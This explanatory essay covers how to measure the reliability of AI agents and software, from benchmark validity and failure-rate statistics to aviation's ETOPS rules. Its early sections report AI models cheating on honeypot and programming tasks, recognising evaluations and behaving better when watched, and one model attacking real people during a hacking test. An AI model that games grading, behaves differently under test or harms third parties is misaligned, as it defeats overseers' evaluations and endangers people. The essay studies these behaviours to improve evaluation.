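The ranking of systems on the same results can depend on what the test is meant to measure. Suppose one agent handles 100 refund requests for an airline and gets 90 right and 10 wrong. Another gets 85 right and passes the other 15 to staff. The first agent is more accurate, but an airline worried about wrongful refunds would choose the second. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that average benchmark accuracy measures capability and that a reliability measure should count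 a justified referral to a person as a success. They would also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. This rule is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

Tests for cheating show how difficult construct validity can be. A honeypot is a task that contains a deliberate opportunity to cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on a honeypot benchmark, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have an exploitable flaw, and peralice concluded that it exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The honeypot score may have partly measured how well a model recognises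 honeypots. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

A researcher could check whether a score measures honesty by changing one thing about the task at a time. If the model cheats less when the task looks more like a test, even though it has the same opportunity to cheat, then the score depends on something other than honesty.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

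From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could detect an official emissions test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road.

Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by putting portable measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in a laboratory. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The laboratory tests were repeatable and reproducible and measured the gases correctly, so only a comparison with ordinary driving could show that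 they were misleading.

AI models can also recognise tests, without anyone writing software for the purpose. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it, and in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

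The tests provide very little evidence about how the model behaves when it does not consider that it might be in a test. Only about 40 in 1,000 test cases would provide any, and those 40 might be unusual in other ways. Good behaviour in the other 960 is weaker evidence about behaviour in normal use than it would be for a boiler, which cannot tell when it is being tested.

The figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse in use, because a model can consider that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it without acting on it. A separate measure by Anthropic comes closer to showing whether the model acts on such a belief. Its investigators examined the model's internal activity in audit transcripts and scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of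 the transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, but cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

How often a model classifies real use as a test also matters, because a model that classified every conversation as a test might behave the same in both settings. OpenAI asked its model GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. The model labelled as tests 5.4 per cent of real conversations, 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations and almost 100 per cent of traditional evaluations. GPT-5.2 could therefore easily recognise traditional evaluations but apparently could not distinguish replays from real use.

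Evidence on the direction of the effect is mixed. Some of it resembles the Volkswagen case:

- Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.
- In one of peralice's honeypots, a single line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent of runs. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent.

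OpenAI researchers found the opposite pattern when they studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), they compared six models, all of which did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation shifted its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted the rate substantially in the other. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest in models that most often stated a wrong purpose, which suggests that some of them failed because they were trying to pass a different test.

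The two patterns are compatible, since the studies used different models and measured different behaviour. Together they mean that an evaluator cannot correct a test score by assuming that real behaviour is always worse. The evaluator has to measure the size and direction of the gap for each class of system and each behaviour.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested is not enough either, because mentions can fall from one model to the next while awareness of tests rises. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent.

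Bad behaviour in a test remains important evidence even if the model thinks or says that the test is a simulation. During a hacking evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

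### Auditing a measure

An audit can begin with the cheapest checks and end with records from use.

1. Write down the claim in its five parts, and say exactly what counts as a failure.
2. Solve a random sample of the tasks by hand. Five tasks drawn at random from τ-bench's original airline set would have included at least one faulty task 97 per cent of the time.
3. Repeat the whole test without changing anything, and report the spread of results as well as the average.
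4. Try the measure on cases with known answers. AISI checked its cheating detector against examples that people had identified by hand. Because the detector could miss cases, the institute treated its counts as lower bounds. OpenAI replayed conversations with a model already in use and checked that the replays gave about the same rates of misbehaviour as the real traffic.
5. Ask a second laboratory to build its own version of the test, including the grader, and then exchange set-ups.
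6. Change details that should not affect the score, such as the wording of a request, and then something that should, such as the opportunity to cheat.
7. Remove the clues that a system could use to recognise the test. In separate runs, tell it that it is being tested and what for. Compare the results.
8. Compare test results with records from use for the same kind of task.

Auditors can often repair a measure that fails an early check, for example by correcting the answer key. If a measure fails the last check, nobody should use it to state how often the technology fails in use, however well it did on the others. It may still be useful for finding kinds of failure.

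Some signs of a failed measure are visible without a full audit:

| Sign | Likely fault | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories differ by more than chance allows | Different software, graders or versions of the system | Have each run the other's set-up |
| Many otherwise capable systems fail the same tasks | Wrong answer key or impossible tasks | Solve those tasks by hand |
| One sentence about testing changes the score | The system responds to signs of a test | Repeat with material from real use |
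| Nearly every system gets a perfect score | Tasks that are too easy, or leaked answers | Write new tasks |
| Test scores rise while field results do not | The test measures something else, or the work in the field has changed | Compare the same kind of task in both |

The last sign is easy to misread, because people give harder work to a system that improves. Suppose an agent used to fail on 10 per cent of a firm's jobs and now fails on only 5 per cent of the same kinds of job. The firm then starts giving it harder jobs, which come to make up a quarter of its work, and it fails on 25 per cent of those. Its overall failure rate is still 10 per cent, even though the agent has improved, as the test showed. The firm can see the improvement only if it records failures separately for each kind of job.

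## How much operation without failure a claim needs

A record without failures can rule out only failure rates high enough to make such a record unlikely. Suppose a program has processed 300 invoices and a trustworthy check found no errors. The program may be perfect, but one that fails on 1 invoice in 200 would also get through 300 without an error about 22 per cent of the time.

### The 3/n rule

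Let *p* be the probability that the program fails on one invoice. If the outcomes are independent, so that a failure on one invoice makes failure on the next neither more nor less likely, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

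The 3 in the 3/*n* rule comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 300 invoices without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. The rule slightly overstates the bound for short records. After 10 uses without a failure it gives 30 per cent, while the exact figure is 26 per cent. For a machine that runs continuously, *n* can be the number of hours it has run without failure.

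The 95 per cent means that a program that fails on more than 1 per cent of invoices has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 in a row. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that this is different from a 95 per cent chance that this particular program fails on less than 1 per cent. To put a probability on the program's failure rate, an assessor needs Bayesian inference, which starts from beliefs about that rate before the test (the prior) and updates them on the results. If the prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, the Bayesian answer almost matches the 3/n rule, but other priors can give very different answers.

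### Records that include failures

Failures raise the bound. When failures are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each count from the average count, μ. After *k* failures, the upper bound comes from the value of μ that would make *k* or fewer failures only 5 per cent likely:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^{j}}{j!} = 0.05$$

Dividing μ by *n* gives the bound on the failure rate.

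| Failures in the record | 95% upper bound | Uses needed to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17,000 |

The tester has to choose the number of uses beforehand. A program that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 3,000 uses. If the tester reacts to a single failure by extending the test to 4,700 uses, the program's chance of passing rises to about 7.6 per cent, and each further extension raises it again. Some statistical methods avoid this problem. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives one for groups of AI agents that remains valid whenever the tester decides to stop.

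### Ladkin and Littlewood's tables

Some software developers tell safety assessors that their product has run for so many hours that it must be reliable enough. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets out how much operation such a claim would need, using failure rates from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Its figures for 95 per cent confidence follow the 3/n rule, and those for 99 per cent confidence use 4.6 instead of 3.

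| Failure rate claimed | Failure-free record for 95% confidence | Failure-free record for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 demands | 300 demands | 460 demands |
| Below 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| Below 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| Below 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 460,000 hours |
| Below 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million hours | 4.6 million hours |
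| Below 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 46 million hours |
| Below 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million hours | 460 million hours |

A single machine would need 34 years to run for 300,000 hours, and 34,000 years to run for 300 million.

Engineers can reach the table's figures for standby systems in practice. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has software that protects the reactor in an emergency, and it was originally required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. According to Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, experts agreed that the evidence supported only 1 in 1,000, which turned out to be enough when the operators re-examined the safety of the whole plant. The early tests were intensive but did not represent real demands well enough to calculate the failure rate directly. After the plant was licensed, engineers ran a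 statistical test of the size that the table gives for 1 in 10,000 at 99 per cent confidence.

### An AI agent and the failures nobody notices

Suppose an airline wants an AI agent to pay refunds without supervision, provided it makes fewer than one serious error per million tasks. A serious error might be paying thousands of pounds to the wrong person. Under the 3/n rule, the agent must first complete three million tasks without a serious error, which takes 300 days at 10,000 tasks a day.

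This assumes that the airline notices every serious error. If it notices only a fifth of them, a record with no known errors is compatible with a true rate five times as high. The airline then needs 15 million tasks with no known errors, or just over four years of work. By then it would probably have replaced the model. If *d* is the fraction of failures that someone detects, the number of clean uses needed to support a failure rate *p* is

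$$n = \frac{3}{d \times p}$$

The fraction of failures that get reported can be very small. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites a US government study of more than 1,000 medical device failures, of which only 1 per cent reached the Food and Drug Administration. Hospitals knew about the others but did not report them. A regulator who relied on such reports would need 100 times as much operation without a reported failure as the simple rule suggests.

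The airline could estimate *d* by planting known errors among the agent's decisions and counting how many its staff catch. The estimate would be too high if planted errors were easier to spot than real ones.

### When the rule applies

Ladkin and Littlewood warn that developers who simply put their operating hours into the formula will usually get an invalid answer. The formula requires that:

- the outcome of each run is independent of earlier runs;
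- the probability of failure stays constant;
- operators detect every failure and record no false ones;
- future inputs have the same distribution as those in the record;
- no unnoticed outside factor affects the software.

Their main example is software with a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. A technician enters this mode by typing a special combination of inputs. The supplier's operating records leave the mode out because nobody regards maintenance as normal use. A customer then installs the software in a plant where the same combination occasionally arises by accident. The plant's inputs otherwise match those in the records, but the software fails whenever the combination appears.

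Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the distribution of inputs must be identical, not merely similar. This is stricter than a modest claim needs. If a fraction of the new inputs is unlike anything in the record, the software can at worst fail on all of them, so the failure rate can rise by at most that fraction. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 triggers the maintenance mode, and the software fails every time. A claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100 would still hold easily, but a claim of fewer than 1 in a million would be wrong by a factor of at least 100, however many failure-free hours the supplier had recorded.

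A program's dependence on outside factors can be just as hard to spot. The developer of one program assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals and used no functions known to rely on them. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

The rule can also fail for software that remembers earlier inputs, because its runs are no longer independent. Ladkin and Littlewood allow for programs that use memory within a run and then return to a known starting state. For example, a temperature monitor may store several readings to work out how fast a tank is heating. An AI agent that starts each task with an empty memory could meet this condition, but one that keeps notes from earlier customers might repeat a mistake for weeks. A conversation of 40 messages should count as one run, since an early misunderstanding can spoil all the later replies.

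A record without failures is much less informative when failures come in clusters. Salako and Zhao use a model with two quantities, the overall failure rate and the probability that a failure on one demand is followed by a failure on the next demand. A program that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 overall has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 demands in a row if its failures are independent. If each failure instead has a 90 per cent chance of being followed immediately by another, the failures come in runs of ten on average, with long failure-free stretches between them, and the same program has a 74 per cent chance of passing 3,000 demands. The tester would need about 30,000 demands to bring that chance down to 5 per cent.

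Repeating the same few tasks causes a similar problem. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested AI models that read official web pages and list the hazard codes for a chemical. They ran three models ten times on each of nine chemicals and got 267 valid results, but put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs on the seven chemicals with more than one hazard code. If those runs are independent, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 4 per cent. If ten runs on one chemical provide no more information than a single run, the bound is 35 per cent. A claim about chemicals in general would require testing more chemicals rather than adding runs on the same ones.

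### Why copies of one AI model fail together

Two copies of an AI model have the same parameters, so a request that makes one fail will often make the other fail too. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this in 18,000 tasks that one agent began and another continued. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks on which at least one failed. Two agents that each failed independently on 40 per cent of tasks would both fail on only 25 per cent of the tasks on which at least one failed.

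Some of this overlap may come from the handover, since an agent that receives bad work is more likely to fail. But the overlap shrank significantly when the researchers replaced one agent's model with a different one, so sharing a model accounted for part of it. Whether the two different models came from the same company made no significant difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that agents built on the same model may fail together, but notes that evidence from systems in use is still limited.

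Shared weaknesses matter most when an operator uses one agent to check another. If an agent misses 1 error in 100 and a checker independently misses 1 in 100, both should miss 1 error in 10,000. If the checker is a copy of the agent, both could miss close to 1 in 100.

Separately written programs do not necessarily fail independently either. Leveson raised this objection to N-version programming, which takes a majority vote among such programs. She and John Knight had programmers write 27 versions of the same program and tested them on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Littlewood, this happens because programmers tend to make similar mistakes and because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 10 per cent of inputs are difficult, and each version fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest.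 Each version then fails on 1 per cent of all inputs. Two versions would fail together on 0.1 per cent, ten times the rate for independent failures, even if their programmers had no tendency to make similar mistakes.

Adding models can also introduce errors from the weaker ones. When Tunctürk and colleagues had three different models vote on the hazard codes, the vote protected against the worst model's errors but was not clearly more accurate than the best model. On the chemicals with several codes, the vote was wrong in 1 of 70 runs, and GPT-5-mini alone was wrong in none.

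For the 3/n rule, a thousand copies that each handle 1,000 separate tasks still provide a million tasks of exposure, because one copy would have made the same mistakes if it had done them all. Related tasks provide less evidence. If a thousand customers ask about the same cancelled flight, their requests resemble a thousand repetitions of one test.

### Butler and Finelli on one failure in a billion hours

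Ordinary testing cannot show that a system meets civil aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example is a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. This is an average of one failure every 10 billion hours, ten times stricter than the aviation target. They calculated how long testing would take, on average, to produce one failure. The last column of the table applies the 3/n rule to the aviation target.

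| Copies under test | Average wait for one failure (Butler and Finelli's example) | Failure-free test to show fewer than one failure per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years | 342,000 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years | 34,200 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years | 3,420 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 34 years |

Flight computers were so expensive that a project could rarely afford to test more than ten.

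To shorten testing, an engineer using N-version programming could test each version to a modest standard and calculate how rarely a majority would fail together, but this calculation assumes that the versions fail independently. The engineer can confirm that only by testing for joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably reveal no joint failures, so the engineer might assume independence and calculate a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low.

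Their argument is about what testers can show, and a system may be much more reliable than anyone can show. Littlewood points out that some systems have proved very reliable in use, although nobody could have demonstrated this beforehand.

### Reliability growth models

Developers fix bugs as they find them, so the failure rate usually falls during testing. A reliability growth model is a formula, fitted to the failure history, for estimating the failure rate of the latest version or later ones. If these estimates were accurate enough, developers might not need to test the final version for so long.

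Butler and Finelli tried this with six programs from an earlier experiment. They fitted a formula in which each fix divides the failure rate by a constant. For program A1, the constant was about 4.1.

| Bugs removed | Measured failure probability per input | Value from the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.0026 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.0021 | 0.0044 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |
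| 6 | 0.00077 | 0.00026 |

If the flight computer handles ten inputs a second, it handles 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure during the flight to one in a billion, the program could fail on no more than about 2.8 inputs in a million billion. According to the formula, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

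Even these figures may be optimistic. After the sixth fix, A1's measured failure rate was already three times the value from the formula, and each of the last three fixes had reduced that rate by a factor of only about 1.5.

Littlewood explains that reliability normally improves more slowly as testing goes on, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early. Those that remain are harder to find, and removing them makes less difference. In one military command system, developers had tested for 6,380 seconds by the 40th failure, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. By the 130th failure, they had tested almost 12 times as long, but the estimated average time to the next failure was less than four times as long. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

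Growth models are still useful for modest reliability targets, where developers can check the forecasts against later failures. For safety-critical software, Littlewood objects to them mainly because the latest fix may have introduced a new fault. He recommends treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free operation since the last fix. His worry is realistic. According to the National Research Council's report, faulty software led to 242 recalls of medical devices in the United States between 1992 and 1998, and in 192 of those cases a change to the software had introduced the defect.

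Pan and colleagues suggest applying growth models to AI systems by treating each retraining or policy update as a repair. But retraining can change behaviour on every kind of task, whereas a traditional bug fix usually changes only a few lines of code. So for a strict claim about an AI agent, Littlewood's restart rule is safer than extrapolating from earlier versions.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

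A record without failures is a weak basis for predicting reliability. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if a system has run for some time without failure, and the assessor has no other information, it has about a 50 per cent chance of running for the same time again before it fails. Under the same conditions, an AI agent that has worked for 1,000 hours without a serious error would have about an even chance of working another 1,000 without one.

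The result follows if the assessor starts by treating all constant failure rates per hour as equally likely. After *t* clean hours, low rates have become more likely than high ones. Averaging over all of them gives the probability of surviving a further *s* hours:

$$P(\text{no failure for } s \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

A system that has run for a given time without failure has a one-half chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. To have a 95 per cent chance of getting through the next year, it would need to have run for 19 years without failure.

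The even chance depends on which prior is used to represent having no information. Jeffreys's prior, another common choice among statisticians, gives more weight to low failure rates and raises the chance to 71 per cent. But under both priors, a short record without failure cannot support a confident forecast over a much longer period. If the period is ten times as long as the record, the chance of getting through it without failure is 9 per cent with Littlewood and Strigini's prior and 30 per cent with Jeffreys's.

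### Adding evidence about design

Assessors usually know more about a system than its test results. They may have read the code, proved that parts of it are correct or used similar systems. Bayesian methods let them combine this knowledge with a record of operation without failure.

Suppose the airline adds a short conventional program that blocks any refund above £500. The program is simple enough that it might never fail. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues examine this possibility in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*. After studying the code, an assessor is 90 per cent sure that it is perfect. The airline needs to know that the program lets through no more than 1 excessive refund in 10,000.

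The assessor has to decide what failure rate the program would have if it were not perfect. The most cautious choice is a rate just above 1 in 10,000, since this breaks the requirement but is the hardest such rate to expose by testing. After *n* clean tests, the probability that the program meets the requirement is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times (1-0.0001)^{n}}$$

Confidence in the claim reaches 95 per cent after about 7,500 tests without failure, compared with 30,000 under the 3/n rule. Conservative Bayesian inference assumes the worst case for everything the assessor has not specified.

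The saving depends heavily on the assessor's initial confidence:

| Initial confidence that the program is perfect | Clean tests needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,000 |
| 50% | 29,000 |
| 70% | 21,000 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts at 95 per cent needs no tests, so the conclusion rests entirely on the study of the code. The 90 per cent prior assumes that assessors who say they are 90 per cent sure are right about nine times in ten. Littlewood cites research showing that physicists tend to be overconfident. If assessors who say 90 per cent are right only 70 per cent of the time, the airline needs 21,000 tests rather than 7,500. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real refund requests. Salako and Zhao found that ignoring doubts about independence can make Bayesian assessments extremely optimistic.

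Littlewood describes how pairing a complex system with a simple backup lets such evidence support a stronger claim. Suppose an AI agent attempts an excessive refund on 1 task in 10,000, and the program that blocks such refunds has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed. If the agent's errors are independent of any flaw in the program, the probability of an excessive refund on a given task is at most 1 in 10,000 times 1 in 100, or one in a million. Demonstrating this directly would take three million tasks without an excessive refund.

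The figure of one in a million is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99 per cent chance that the blocking program stops every excessive refund, and a 1 per cent chance that it stops none, in which case the airline would see 100 excessive refunds per million tasks. An insurer covering many airlines with different blocking programs could reasonably use the average, but an airline with one program should also prepare for the higher rate.

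A strong prior is hard to justify for language models themselves. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that very high confidence requires a thorough understanding of how a critical component works inside, as well as testing. Engineers can understand 50 lines of code that enforce a refund limit that thoroughly, but not yet a large neural network.

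Design evidence does not overturn Butler and Finelli's argument either. With the same 90 per cent prior, showing fewer than one failure per billion hours would still take about 750 million hours without failure, or 85,000 years on one machine. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies conservative Bayesian inference to driverless cars, also concludes that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

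### Testing faster than real use

A short test can cover years of operation if the system acts rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take, on average, to produce one failure in their example if each test takes a tenth of a second. It would take 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 32 years for one that receives an input every hour, and 16 days for one that receives an input every month.

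They warn that systems with fewer inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that someone also has to check each answer. For AI agents, checking can take up most of the time. If a refund task takes two minutes, 1,000 copies of an agent working in parallel can finish three million tasks in just over four days. If a person needs five minutes to check each task, the checking takes 250,000 hours, or about 140 years of full-time work. An automatic checker would be faster, but its errors would reduce the fraction of failures that the airline detects.

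Accelerated tests can also make the conditions harder. Pan and colleagues distinguish between running more tasks, giving the agent difficult or corrupted inputs, and disturbing its surroundings, for instance by making its tools fail. Harder conditions expose weaknesses sooner, but testers cannot work out the failure rate in normal use from the results unless they know how often each condition occurs in practice. The tests must also resemble real use closely enough that the agent does not behave differently because it recognises a test.

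### Large fleets

Butler and Finelli wrote about expensive flight computers, but companies now run some software on millions of devices. A million copies running continuously accumulate three billion hours in 125 days. If none fails and the conditions of the 3/n rule hold, the manufacturer can claim fewer than one failure per billion hours. The same arithmetic determines how many miles driverless cars must cover before anyone can compare their fatal crashes with those of human drivers.

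However, the fleet's record covers only 125 days of events in the outside world. A trigger that occurs about once a year, such as a holiday rush or the change to summer time, could easily fall outside that period. For a trigger that occurs at random, once a year on average, the chance of missing it is 71 per cent. When a trigger does occur, every copy may fail on the same day. A manufacturer should therefore report the calendar period as well as the total hours, and check whether the record includes the rare events that matter.

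The fleet must also run the same version throughout, and its users must report failures. Most importantly, the evidence comes only after people have begun to rely on the product, so the public bears the risk while operating hours accumulate. Aviation regulators limit that risk by requiring a low rate of engine shutdowns before they let twin-engine airliners fly far from an airport.

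## Widening permitted use as experience accumulates, and testing again after changes

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, so an engine failure is dangerous mainly when the nearest airport is far away. Regulators can limit how far from an airport the aircraft may fly, and relax the limit as its engines prove reliable. The US programme for this, ETOPS (originally short for "extended twin-engine operations"), is a clear case of tying permission to a measured failure rate.

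### The 60-minute limit and the programme of 1985

The limit on how far twin-engine airliners may fly from an airport dates to 1936, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). Airlines flying aircraft with two piston engines then had to show that there were usable airfields at least every 100 miles along a route. A 1953 rule required aircraft with two or three engines to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport. Since 1964, that rule has applied only to twin-engine aircraft.

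Jet engines later became much more reliable, and airlines asked to fly farther from airports. The FAA (2007) describes how it relaxed its limit in steps. In 1977 it allowed flights in the Caribbean up to 75 minutes from an airport. In June 1985 it began the ETOPS programme with a limit of 120 minutes, because airlines wanted to fly twin-engine aircraft from the United States to Europe. It raised the limit to 180 minutes in 1988. ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004.

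The manufacturer obtains approval for a combination of aircraft and engine, and each airline then has to show that it can maintain and operate that combination. The basic requirement for an airline is 12 months' experience with the combination before it flies up to 120 minutes from an airport, and another 12 months at that distance before it flies up to 180 minutes. The FAA also lets airlines substitute other evidence of competence, and most have done so.

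### Shutdown rates and double failures

The rule for manufacturers, the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, requires the world fleet of a combination to complete 250,000 engine-hours. An engine-hour is one engine running for one hour, so 34 twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day would need about a year. The rate of in-flight shutdowns must then be low enough for the distance:

| Flying time from an airport | Most shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Most shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours |
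|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2 |

If the rate is between 0.02 and 0.05, the manufacturer can still get approval for 120 minutes, but it has to list changes that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

The FAA calculates the shutdown rate over the latest 12 months and includes short flights as well as long ones. It counts cases where a pilot switches an engine off and on again, even if the engine then runs normally. It excludes cases where an engine keeps running but can't produce the thrust the pilot wants, though manufacturers must report these separately and look for their causes.

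Passengers are mainly at risk if both engines fail, which is far too rare to measure directly. The FAA instead measures single shutdowns, which are common enough to count and usually survivable, and uses them to estimate the risk of a double failure. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, the chance that either engine fails during a ten-hour flight is about 1 in 2,500. The chance that the other engine fails independently within the next three hours is about 1 in 17,000. Both would happen on about 1 flight in 42 million, even if the aircraft were always three hours from an airport. Demonstrating such a low rate directly would take about 125 million flights without a double failure.

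The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) expresses the same reasoning as an index:

$$\text{EEI} = L \times D \times E^2$$

*L* is the length of the route, *D* is the average distance to an airport and *E* is the shutdown rate. The rate is squared because two engines have to fail. Halving it from 0.02 to 0.01 allows the average distance to quadruple, from 800 to 3,200 nautical miles on a route of 5,500, without raising the index. The FAA concluded that at a rate of 0.01, independent engine failures no longer needed to limit the distance. Other equipment, such as the cargo hold's fire suppression system, limits it instead.

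The calculation assumes that the engines fail independently, the same assumption Butler and Finelli criticised in software. The FAA acknowledges that the index leaves out shared causes, such as volcanic ash, contaminated fuel and maintenance errors, and calls these the biggest threat. An Eastern Airlines L-1011 nearly lost all three engines after mechanics fitted the same part incorrectly on each. One precaution is that no single person services both engines of an aircraft at the same time.

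### Five shutdowns in 250,000 hours

A combination with five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours has a measured rate of 0.02 and meets the standard for 180 minutes. But because five is a small number, the two-sided 95 per cent interval for the true rate is wide, from roughly 0.006 to 0.047. (The one-sided upper bound, calculated as in the previous section, is 0.042.) An engine whose true rate is 0.03 has about a 24 per cent chance of having five or fewer shutdowns in that time, and one whose true rate is 0.02 has a 38 per cent chance of having more than five.

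Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.02 would require the fleet to have no more than one shutdown in 250,000 hours. Even no shutdowns would not be enough for the limit of 0.01, because the upper bound would still be 0.012.

The problem is worse for a single airline. The FAA gives the example of ten aircraft that accumulate 73,000 engine-hours in a year. One shutdown puts their rate at 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the limit of 0.01, and it stays there for 12 months. If the true rate is exactly 0.01, such an airline has about a 52 per cent chance of at least one shutdown in any year. The FAA has therefore said it will not withdraw an airline's approval solely because of a high rate. It looks first at what caused the shutdowns and what the airline has done about them.

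### A cause and a correction for each shutdown

The count is too small to be the only basis for the decision, so the rule also requires the manufacturer to list every shutdown and loss of thrust control in the world fleet. For each, the manufacturer must give the circumstances, the cause and a corrective action it has shown to be effective. The corrections go into a document that airlines must follow to fly ETOPS routes.

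This requirement is older than the limits on the rate. Between 1985 and 1988 the FAA had no numerical standard for engines and followed what it calls a "fix all problems" approach, adding new corrections as new problems appeared. Airlines objected to the constant compulsory upgrades. Once the FAA had a numerical standard, it could monitor the rate instead of revising the list of corrections after every problem.

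The rule waives the corrective action in three cases:

- The manufacturer cannot determine the cause.
- A correction is not technically feasible.
- The world-fleet rate is already at or below 0.02 for approval up to 180 minutes, or 0.01 for approval beyond that.

Boeing and the engine maker General Electric had proposed letting a manufacturer whose rate was too high stop looking for corrections once it had found enough to bring the predicted rate down to the limit. The FAA refused, because it had learned from earlier approvals that manufacturers needed to correct as many causes as possible to make up for problems nobody had yet foreseen.

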